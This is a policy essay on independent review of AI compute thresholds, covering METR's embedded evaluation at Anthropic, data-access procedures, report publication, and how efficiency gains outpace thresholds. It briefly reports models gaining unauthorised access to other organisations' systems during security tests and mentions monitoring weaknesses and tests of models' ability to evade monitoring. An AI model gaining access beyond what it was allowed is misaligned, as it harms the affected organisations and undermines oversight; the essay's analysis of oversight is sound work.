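In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Apollo Research reported in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that other leading developers made the same commitment that month, but warned that the idea might achieve little if the evaluators lacked access or resources. OpenAI has since published principles for third-party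 assessments, but Anthropic's arrangement is better documented.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expected to spend at least $1 billion on embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. On 15 October, it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

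Two reviews that METR published over the following weeks show how much access can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the company's August risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

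The second review had much deeper access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including training compute and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

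In its public report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as large but short of a doubling in speed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was a speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public description was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a figure well below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

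A compute report could mislead a regulator even if every figure in it was accurate, so the reviewer should compare at least some reports with the records behind them. Companies will resist sharing those records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as its example of commercially sensitive data that the company cannot share publicly, and those are the records a compute reviewer would most want.

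A request for records can also expose mistakes before anyone outside the company reads the records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and scanning it revealed a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A reviewer who demands records should also ask how the company searched for them, because even an honest search can miss some.

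A compute reviewer could not simply copy the embedded evaluator model. METR's November assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time and covered one company. Two engineers each working 45 weeks a year could do three such assessments a year and nothing else. Embedded evaluators also work at the company's invitation, whereas bank supervisors have a legal right to see the books. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making embedded evaluators part of frontier AI legislation. If Congress did so, the same law should let the reviewer read the evaluators' notes, which would often save the company from answering the same question twice.

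### A procedure for getting company data

A compute reviewer should begin with the regulator's records. The regulator already holds licence files, compute reports and companies' answers to its questions, so the reviewer can read them there without creating another copy. These records also show what officials knew when they made a decision. If BIS said its limit was working but had never asked a provider for a usage log, the reviewer could report that without contacting any company.

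If the reviewer can't answer a question about the rule from the regulator's files, it would write to the company. The letter should name the records and the period it wants, and explain which question they would help answer. The company may reply that a different record would be more useful, and it will often be right. If they haven't agreed after perhaps 14 days, the reviewer could issue a binding notice.

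The reviewer's engineer would then read the records at the company's premises, on a computer with no internet connection. The engineer must be able to search the full logs, because a company that prepares extracts also decides what the engineer can find. The reviewer should own the search history, since it would show the company which of its customers were under suspicion.

The engineer would leave with notes and totals but not the logs. If a finding depends on a record that the company might later dispute, the company would keep the file and the reviewer would keep its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so the reviewer could later show whether anyone had altered the file. Deleting the file would have to be an offence.

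Before the visit, the company should receive a list of everyone who will read its records, so that it can object to anyone on it, for instance because of a conflict of interest. METR already restricts access in a similar way on a small scale. Under its confidentiality rules, only researchers working on an evaluation can see the output of an unreleased model, and staff refer to the model and its developer by an animal codename (METR, 2026). A compute reviewer should keep a separate list for each company, so that nobody reads two competitors' training logs unless the review requires a comparison.

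Some disputes over access will remain, and the regulator shouldn't settle them because the reviewer is judging its work. A judge with clearance and a technical adviser could decide, within about three weeks, whether a record is relevant and on what conditions the reviewer may read it. A claim of trade secrecy could justify stricter conditions but should never be enough to refuse access. If a government agency refuses access, the responsible minister should have to sign the refusal, and the reviewer should be free to tell the legislature.

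### A developer with a secret training method

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^25 operations and counts every run that trained the released model, but not abandoned experiments. A developer reports that its new model took 8 × 10^24 operations, and the regulator accepts this. The reviewer then selects the case as part of a sample.

The regulator's file contains one letter from the developer and no sign that anyone checked the figure it reported, so the reviewer asks the cloud provider for its hardware logs. They show 10,000 server H100s running for 45 days at 40% of full speed, or about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The developer says it used the operations above its reported figure for experiments. It refuses to share its training records because the names and order of the jobs would reveal a new method that its competitors would want.

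The reviewer doesn't need most of what the developer wants to protect. The engineer asks for a list of jobs with each one's start time, number of operations, and hashes of the parameter file it started from and the file it produced. The developer can replace the job names with numbers. Nobody asks for code, training data or the parameters themselves. The engineer finds the file that became the released model, looks for the job that produced it, then for the job that produced that job's starting file, and so on back to the first job.

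If this chain of jobs adds up to 8 × 10^24 operations, the developer's figure was right and its method stays secret. But the engineer might find that the developer made the final file by averaging the parameters of four others. In that case, the developer had trained one model with 6 × 10^24 operations, made four copies, and trained each copy separately with another 2 × 10^24. Its total of 8 × 10^24 included only one of the copies. Counting all four gives 1.4 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

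The reviewer now needs the secret information, because it can't tell whether the other three copies were abandoned experiments without knowing what the averaging was for. The developer objects, and the dispute goes to the judge, who lets one named engineer read the description of the averaging step on site without taking a copy. The engineer concludes that all four copies contributed to the released model.

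The reviewer can then report that the regulator accepted a figure without checking it, and that the law is unclear about runs a developer later combines. Neither point requires publishing the method, but even a general mention of combined runs may give competitors a hint, so the reviewer would have to word it carefully.

The developer may have broken the law, but the reviewer can't decide whether it did. If the reviewer passes the records to the regulator, every other company will treat a visit from the reviewer as the start of a prosecution. If the reviewer withholds them, a public official is keeping quiet about a possible violation. One solution is to bar the regulator from using anything the reviewer obtained by compulsion, except where lives or national security are in danger, but to let the reviewer point out which check the regulator had failed to make. The regulator could then demand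 the same list of jobs under its own powers. Developers might reasonably complain that this only adds a step before the same result, but it would at least give them the ordinary protections of an investigation.

### Whether the files would attract spies

A reviewer who can read the records of every large cloud company would interest foreign intelligence services, and probably some competitors. Small organisations that handle AI companies' secrets already attract attackers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that somebody had stolen a key giving access to public AI models, and that attackers had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed that nobody had accessed sensitive information in either incident.

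The reviewer could add to the security risk even though the regulator's database is already a larger target and most of what the reviewer reads would stay where it was. The reviewer's notes could be more useful to a spy than the original records, because they would combine intelligence reports with data from competing companies and identify which customers looked suspicious. An early draft of a review might also describe a gap in the rule months before the regulator could close it.

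These notes therefore need more protection than their size suggests. Anything that draws on intelligence should stay in a government secure room. For company data, METR's precautions are a reasonable starting point. It allows access to most services only from approved devices, monitors its systems for unusual activity, and logs slips and near misses. It also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting name on the screen outside a conference room. Even saying that METR lacks access to a certain model can reveal something, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. Similarly, people could infer a good deal from knowing that a compute reviewer was visiting a particular data centre.

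The best way for a reviewer to protect secrets is to hold fewer of them. It never needs a copy of a model's parameters, which a thief would want most, and it rarely needs the name of an intelligence source. It could delete its notes on a company once the period for disputing the report ends, keeping only the hashes. If information leaked anyway, the reviewer should have to tell the affected companies within days, as those companies would have to tell their customers.

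None of this controls what people remember. An engineer who has read how a developer trains its models will still know it after the notes are gone, and may later work for a competitor. The reviewer should therefore let people read about training methods only after it has failed to answer the question from the meter readings and job lists.

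## Reporting to legislatures and the public

A reviewer has to tell legislators what it found without revealing secrets from the records it read. Governments usually keep some control over this reporting, even when they have little control over the review.

### Who receives the report and who can cut it

The *Terrorism Act 2006* requires the Home Secretary to lay each report by Britain's terrorism reviewer before Parliament as soon as they are satisfied that this will not prejudice any criminal proceedings. The section on the reviewer sets no deadline in days and gives the Home Secretary no express power to remove passages, although officials check the draft for security problems first.

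For the newer British post, which covers espionage and foreign interference, the *National Security Act 2023* (2023) instead lets the Home Secretary remove material from a report after consulting the reviewer. The grounds include national security, crime prevention, the country's economic well-being and, more vaguely, the public interest. The minister must tell Parliament whether they have removed anything.

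These grounds would probably cover a cloud company's chip counts. But "economic well-being" might also cover a finding that a compute rule was driving investment abroad, which Parliament would need to know. The minister does not have to tell Parliament how much they removed, so Parliament could receive the same statement whether the minister cut one customer's name or a forty-page chapter.

In Australia, the Monitor decides what sensitive material to leave out of reports to parliament. The 2021 text on the Federal Register of Legislation requires a Monitor whose report contains such material to write a second, declassified version. The Monitor may consult ministers about what counts as sensitive. The responsible minister receives both versions and presents the declassified one to parliament. That minister was the prime minister until 2018 and has been the Attorney-General since, according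 to INSLM's *Previous Reviews*.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports directly to the president and congressional committees at least twice a year. Its statute requires it to keep reports unclassified as far as possible, put classified material in an annex and include any dissenting views. No minister can hold a report back, but the agencies control what is classified, so the board has to negotiate with them. For a 2014 report on foreign surveillance, the agencies declassified more than 100 facts at the board's request.

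An earlier version of the board was part of the White House, where officials made more than 200 changes to its first report to Congress in 2007. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest, and Congress made the board an independent agency later that year.

A compute reviewer should write both versions itself, as in Australia, and send them directly to the legislature, as in the United States. An agency should be able to object to a passage, but only in writing. If the reviewer agrees to a cut, the public version should show how much was removed and why (for example, nine pages on grounds of trade secrecy), so that legislators can at least ask about the missing material.

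### How long publication takes

The government published all of David Anderson's early reports within three weeks of receiving them, although he once had to remind it of a promise to Parliament to act promptly. Hall, a later reviewer, has waited longer. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) says he usually delivers a draft in November for publication early the next year. His report on 2022 came out in November 2024, and his report on 2023 in July 2025. If he delivered those drafts in the usual month, publication took about a year for the first and eight months for the second. Hall expressed regret about the delays, but the law sets no deadline for the Home Office to publish.

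Australia has always had a deadline for tabling the Monitor's reports, but it was weak at first. The prime minister had 15 sitting days to table a report, and parliament sits for only part of the year. Bret Walker, the first Monitor, submitted a report in December 2012, and the government released it in May 2013 on federal budget day, when most political journalists were busy. Civil Liberties Australia found that governments of both main parties had tabled the Monitor's first three reports on the last permitted day.

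The limit for tabling annual reports is now 15 sitting days or 30 calendar days, whichever is sooner, according to *Annual Reports* by the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM). A 30-day limit also applied to the Monitor's review of the legal definition of a terrorist act, which went to the Attorney-General on 20 October 2026. The Monitor said that tabling usually comes near the end of the period because the government needs time to consider a report, and declined to comment on the contents until then. The report was public by 23 November, when *Law Council lauds report on Criminal Code's 'terrorist act' definition* (So, 2026) described lawyers' reactions to it. Governments still wait before tabling reports, but for about a month instead of up to five.

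A one-month deadline would also suit a compute reviewer, provided the reviewer could publish the report if the government missed it. Companies should check the facts before the month begins. Otherwise, a company that disliked the report could use up the month with objections. Britain's exception for criminal proceedings is reasonable but too broad for this purpose. If prosecutors are pursuing a chip smuggler, the reviewer could withhold the pages about that case and publish the rest.

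### Who has to answer

Neither the section of British law on the terrorism reviewer nor the 2021 version of the Australian act requires the government to respond to a report. The Home Office does respond, but how long it takes varies widely.

| Report | Published | Government response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism Acts in 2011 | June 2012 | March 2013 | About 9 months |
| Terrorism Acts in 2013 | 22 July 2014 | 12 March 2015 | Nearly 8 months |
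| Terrorism Acts in 2014 | September 2015 | November 2016 | 14 months |
| Terrorism Acts in 2022 | November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Less than a month |
| Terrorism Acts in 2023 | 15 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 | About 5 months |

After the nine-month wait, Anderson got a nine-page reply to his 140-page report. He recorded the 14-month wait on his official website, where he called the response "a mixed bag". The dates of the other responses come from three Home Secretaries: May (2015), in *Report by Independent Reviewer of Terrorism*; Cooper (2024), in *Response to the 2022 annual report*; and Mahmood (2025), in *Terrorism Legislation*. Cooper replied quickly to a report that had come out unusually late, so officials may well have been drafting the reply before the report came out. When the government laid the next report before Parliament on 29 April 2026, the Home Office promised a formal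 response only "in due course" (*Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, 2026).

A government can also reply quickly but say very little. The government laid Hall's first report on state threats before Parliament on 16 December 2025. A Home Office statement that day, *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025), again promised a formal response in due course, but the response carries the same date. In *Government response to the report of the Independent Reviewer*, Jarvis (2025) described Hall's three recommendations as "well considered" without plainly accepting any of them.

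Even when a government fully accepts a recommendation, it may not commit to carrying it out. Mahmood (2025), in *Response to the 2023 annual report*, accepted seven of Hall's ten recommendations, partly accepted two and rejected one. One of the seven was that the government should collect and publish figures on two new police powers. Mahmood promised to start work on collecting the data, but described publication only as "the aspiration". In his next report, Hall wrote that the government had agreed "to look at the possibility" of publishing them.

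Anderson warned against judging a reviewer by the number of recommendations the government accepts. The Treasury adopted all 12 of his recommendations on asset freezing, but they concerned procedure and attracted little public attention. He also recommended that people arrested under the Terrorism Act should be able to apply for bail, expecting the government to refuse, which it did. Other recommendations were meant for the police or were long-term hopes. If a law works well, the most useful report may recommend nothing. Anderson also found that officials sometimes did more in private than they admitted in their bland replies.

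A count of accepted recommendations would also depend on when it was made. Mahmood's letter listed several of Hall's older recommendations that had reached a bill only in 2025. One of these, from his 2021 report, was for a new court order to divert children from terrorism. A count made a year earlier would have treated them all as failures. Judging a compute reviewer on its acceptance rate would also teach it to recommend easy changes, such as clearer forms, and to avoid recommending changes to the 12,000,000 TPP limit.

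In November 2013 Walker complained that there had been "no apparent response" to any of the 21 recommendations he had made the year before. The Attorney-General's Department's *Reports of the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM)*, a page listing the government's replies, says some reports have no reply because they contained no recommendations that needed one, the government had considered the recommendations, or later laws had overtaken them. One of these explanations may be true of each report, but readers cannot tell which, or what the government decided.

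A legal duty to respond would help, but probably less than one might expect. The Australian government is supposed to answer parliamentary committees within six months, but missing the deadline has few consequences. According to *Lack of courage* (2026), a page on Australian MP Kate Chaney's website, the government had missed the deadline for 50 reports by March 2026, about half of them by more than a year.

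For compute rules, the agency could have 90 days to reply to each recommendation separately. Each reply would have to say what the agency would change and by when, or why it refused. If the agency missed the deadline, its head would have to explain why at a public hearing. The reviewer would check the promised changes the following year, which would discourage acceptances like the one on police statistics. Some questions will take longer, particularly if the agency has to collect new data, and for these it could give an interim answer with a date for the full one.

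### When a law is about to expire

Agencies have more reason to take a reviewer seriously when they need the legislature's approval. In October 2014, when the Australian government was asking parliament for new counter-terrorism powers, the Attorney-General's Department gave the committee examining the bill a list of responses to the Monitor's recommendations.

The clearest American case began in January 2014, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on a National Security Agency programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand business records relevant to an investigation. Three of the board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government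 should end it. The board found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

Congress did not act for more than a year, and a reform bill failed in the Senate in November 2014. But Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and in May a federal appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, a day late. The act ended the agency's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. As the board had recommended, it also let outside lawyers argue before the secret surveillance court.

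The board deserves only part of the credit, because Edward Snowden had exposed the programme, the court had ruled against it, and the expiry date forced a vote. The board contributed evidence about whether the programme worked, from people who had seen the classified record. Without that evidence, members of Congress would have had to rely mostly on the agencies' own account of their successes.

The board's review of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had a different outcome. Section 702 lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, which also picks up their messages with Americans. In July 2014 the board found the programme valuable and its core lawful, and recommended tighter procedures. Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018 for six years.

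The board's next report on Section 702 came out in September 2023, three months before the power was due to expire. All the members thought the programme valuable, but they split three to two over court approval for searches. Congress extended the power until April 2024 to give itself more time. An amendment to require a warrant for most such searches then failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Congress renewed the power for two years, with new limits on FBI searches but no general warrant requirement.

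The expiry dates guaranteed that Congress would discuss both programmes, but not that it would follow the board's advice. Ending a programme that had produced little was probably easier than restricting one that even its critics on the board considered useful. Timing a report to an expiry date also requires a working board, and dismissals in January 2025 left the board without a quorum.

An agency rule such as the BIS limit normally stays in force until someone changes it. Congress could require BIS to justify the limit every two years, with the reviewer's report due four months before each deadline. If officials miss the deadline, the old limit should continue for perhaps 90 days while they decide. Otherwise, a company could sign a large rental contract during the gap.

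Legislators may not use the report fairly. In January 2014, nine speakers in a House of Commons debate cited one of Anderson's reports in support of various propositions, and he found that his reports tend to be "selectively brandished" by politicians in heated debates. A compute reviewer could make selective use harder by stating each main finding in a sentence or two, along with how confident the reviewer is and what would change the reviewer's mind.

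### Company secrets in a public report

A compute reviewer's findings could move share prices, a problem Anderson rarely faced. If the reviewer reports that a cloud company earns a third of its revenue from customers who will soon need BIS licences, investors may sell immediately, and anyone who saw the draft could sell first. The reviewer should keep a list of everyone who has seen a draft, ban them from trading in the companies concerned, and publish when stock markets are closed. It should also give companies only a few days to check the passages about them, since each extra day adds to the risk of a leak.

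Publishing everything in one open report would let engineers outside government check the reviewer's calculations and let legislators read it without special permission. This would work well for California's current law, where the main question is often whether a published document meets a published standard. For the BIS rule, an open report would have to omit customer names and chip counts, so its findings might seem unsupported.

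A closed annex, which only cleared readers can see, could contain those details. But it is hard to get legislators to read an annex, and sometimes even to get it to them. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, the Justice Department supplied a classified summary of the phone records programme for members to read. The House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, so many members voted without a chance to see it. The law should therefore state which legislators can read a compute annex, and let them bring a cleared engineer.

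Companies would also worry that a member of Congress could read out a customer list from an annex during a debate, since members cannot be prosecuted for what they say there. This is unlikely, but the reviewer should still leave out anything that legislators don't need for the vote. They may need to know that a weapons manufacturer owns a customer, but almost never what that customer pays per chip.

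When there are few companies, competitors can use aggregated statistics, which combine several companies' figures, to estimate each other's figures. Suppose three providers rent 20 million, 8 million and 0.5 million TPP to Chinese-owned customers, and the reviewer publishes the total of 28.5 million. The second-largest provider can subtract its own 8 million and learn that the other two rent 20.5 million between them. If it knows that the third is tiny, it can estimate very closely how much the largest provider rents to these customers.

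Statistical agencies have a test for this, often called the p-percent rule. If x₁ is the largest company's figure and R is the combined figure of everyone except the two largest, the agency withholds the total when

R < (p/100) × x₁

With p set at 10, R would have to be at least 2 million in this example, but it is only 0.5 million, so the reviewer should withhold the total. With only two companies, R is zero, and each can calculate the other's figure exactly from the total. Publishing a range may still be safe. If the reviewer published "between 20 and 40 million", the second-largest provider could conclude only that its competitors together rent out between 12 and 32 million, while legislators would learn roughly how much computing power was involved.

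### A finding about two or three companies

Publishing ranges instead of exact figures can hide amounts but not what a company did. Suppose only three providers rent out chips on a scale that matters for the BIS rule, and two of them accept whatever customers say about their own parent companies. If the reviewer publishes that "two of three" providers made no further checks, the third will immediately know that both its competitors failed to check. Journalists could identify the two with perhaps a day of phone calls.

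The reviewer can often avoid the problem by writing about the regulator. If BIS had files showing that the two providers checked nothing, and BIS did not follow up, the reviewer could state in the open report that BIS relied on ownership claims that nobody had verified. Legislators could act on that without knowing either provider's name. The annex would name the providers and list how much compute they rented out.

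This doesn't work if the finding depends on one company's unusual design. Suppose only one provider has a network that lets a customer use chips at five sites almost as if they were at one site, and the network falls just outside the definition of "linked data centers". Any useful description of this gap would identify the provider to the rest of the industry and show customers how to get around the limit until BIS changed the definition.

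The reviewer should tell BIS about such a gap immediately and give it a short, fixed period to act, perhaps 60 days, before publishing. The open report should then describe the gap and name the provider if readers would identify it anyway. Vague hints would be worse for the provider's competitors, since investors might suspect the wrong company. The report should also state that the provider's design was lawful, if it was, and print a short reply if the company wants to give one. Network details would stay in the annex. Technical secrets lose their value quickly, so the annex could become public after 18 months unless the company persuaded a judge that publication would still do serious harm.

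Companies could object that a reviewer who cannot decide cases should not damage a business by naming it. They would have a strong argument if the report suggested guilt, or if the name added nothing to the finding. But if only two or three companies matter, a ban on identifying any of them in reports would keep the most important findings from the public. Some companies would cooperate less with a reviewer who can name them, which is one reason to name a company only when the finding makes no sense otherwise.

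### Saying that somebody refused access

Anderson regarded a public complaint as a last resort. If the government withheld relevant information, he could tell Parliament or the media, and both sides knew it. The US board must report an unreasonable refusal to the head of the agency concerned, who may have approved the refusal.

A compute reviewer should have an express right to publish which office withheld records, what kind of records they were and which question this left unanswered. Ministers should not be able to remove that statement, since a department embarrassed by it might cut it in "the public interest". If the National Security Council withheld its analysis of the 12,000,000 TPP limit, the reviewer could write that it had asked for the analysis, had not received it and could not judge whether the limit was justified. Without that statement, readers might take the reviewer's silence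 as approval.

The reviewer should publicly name a company that refuses access only if it still refuses after a judge orders disclosure. The company should have the chance to put its case to the judge who handles such disputes before it is named, because it may have a good legal reason for refusing, and an early accusation of obstruction could lower its share price before anyone had considered that reason.

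A public complaint works only if people notice it. Anderson found that the government paid attention most promptly when it knew he was about to discuss a sensitive subject in public, and Hall has taken listeners' calls on radio phone-ins. Few listeners are likely to call about linked data centres, so a compute reviewer would probably do better with a guaranteed hearing before a legislative committee within two weeks of each report. The head of the agency would have to answer the committee's questions on the same day.

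## How fast a review must be to stay useful

A prompt hearing is of limited use if the report covers a year that ended long ago. On 29 April 2026, the Home Office laid before Parliament Britain's report on how its terrorism laws operated in 2024, 16 months after that year ended. A one-month publication deadline would remove only part of the delay, because the reviewer, Jonathan Hall, usually delivers his draft in the November after the year it covers.

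This is probably acceptable for terrorism law, since police question travellers at ports in much the same way from one year to the next. A compute threshold becomes outdated faster because algorithmic efficiency is rising, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

### What 16 months does to a threshold

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then estimated how much extra compute improves capability by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama. Meta trained the models in each family the same way but with different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues attributed the improvement that compute could not explain to better algorithms.

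Their model is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

and over 16 months it would fall by a factor of

6^(16/12) ≈ 11

At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations (California's threshold) to reach at the end of 2024 would have taken about 9 × 10^24 (just below the EU's threshold) by the end of April 2026.

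The same arithmetic applies to the BIS limit on rented chips. A customer who stays just under the limit would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a reviewer writing at the end of 2026 might conclude that it leaves a wide safety margin. On the British timetable, that conclusion would appear in April 2028. By then, such a customer using the newest training methods could take just under a year to reach the capability that had required 10^26 operations.

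The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three Llama families were fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. A rate of fiftyfold a year would compound to a fall of about 180 times over 16 months. Older estimates are lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, it would halve once during the British delay. Later research, cited in the law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, put the halving time at about nine months for both image classifiers and language models.

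Ho and colleagues measured average performance on tests that lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking, could fall at a quite different rate. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, but lacked the data to check this. They left out models that learned from a stronger model's outputs, although this is one of the cheapest ways for a company to catch up. A company with enough compute for 9 × 10^24 operations still needs the methods and data, which the leading developers mostly keep secret.

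The estimate also predates a period of possibly faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later stages of training. On OpenAI's test data, this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so the faster decline does not translate directly into a new efficiency rate.

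These figures give a rough answer to how fast a review must be. Suppose a finding about a threshold stays useful until the compute needed for the capability in question has halved. At sixfold a year, that takes

12 × ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 4.6 months

Doubling takes six months at fourfold growth a year and less than three months at twentyfold. A more tolerant legislator might accept a tenfold error, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds, but the reviewer would still have only about 15 months.

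### Leading models below 10^26 operations

The American thresholds already have this problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high.

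On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which California also counts. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26.

Under SB 53, a model counts as a "frontier model" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A Claude model could therefore be among the best in the world without legally being a frontier model, and Anthropic would not have to publish a release report for it. The law still covers Anthropic if any of its models exceeds the threshold, but it would not cover a new company at all if its equally good models were all below the threshold. New York's law will use the same threshold from January.

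*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and giving lawmakers a way to update it. The right update depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers are worried about a particular capability, such as help with making a weapon, they should lower the threshold as that capability takes less compute to achieve. If they want to supervise only the few most advanced developers, they should adjust the threshold to match the compute those developers use, which could mean raising it.

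California's AB 1 would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which would make up for about 15 months of efficiency gains at a rate of sixfold a year. If lawmakers cut the 10^26 threshold sixfold every year, after three years it would be about 5 × 10^23 operations. 1,000 H100s can perform that many in two weeks, so the law would then apply to many start-ups and some universities.

Another possibility is to measure pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss figures but objected to using loss alone, because it does not include the effects of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored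 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own safety risks.

Developers could also manipulate loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, pointed out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability. They still thought a limit on loss could be useful alongside other measures.

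Anthropic would combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI already does. Independent evaluators with access to the company would take part. These measures are closer to lawmakers' concerns than a count of operations, but they are harder to check, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model could escape monitoring, while an engineer can add up operations from a list of training jobs. Anthropic would also be subject to whatever measure replaced the threshold. If legislators followed its advice, a reviewer whose remit covered only compute would lose part of its job, which is another reason to let the legislature add laws to the remit by name.

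SB 53 already requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model each year and advise the legislature on whether to update it. The listing for the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's statement. One of the criteria in its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* is whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. An independent reviewer with access to Anthropic's records could help by finding out which models were below 10^26, and by how much.

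The department can only recommend changes. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the final law leaves this to the legislature. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 13 months after Kaplan's statement. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall about sevenfold in that time.

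A reviewer therefore gains little by being much faster than whoever can change the rule. In California, an accurate report at the start of the legislative session may be worth more than a hurried one in August. BIS can change its limits overnight, and the European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, so reviewers of those rules have more reason to hurry.

### Rules that ended before anyone reviewed them

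President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 introduced the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. The department sent the leading companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, so the first American compute reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. Britain took longer than that to publish its report on 2024.

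In September 2024 BIS proposed turning the survey into a permanent reporting requirement. BIS's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the survey as a pilot. According to the law firm WSGR, the requirement would have applied to companies that planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. They would have had 30 days to answer BIS's first questions and would then have filed updates every quarter. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It took comments until 11 October but does not appear to have issued a final rule.

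The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader, with a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026 but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a control on foreign-made chips.

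| Rule | Began | What happened to it | Report on its first calendar year, with a 16-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting under the executive order | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | April 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal | September 2024 | Apparently never final | April 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly removed November 2026 | April 2027 |
| BIS remote-access rule | November 2026 | In force | April 2028 |

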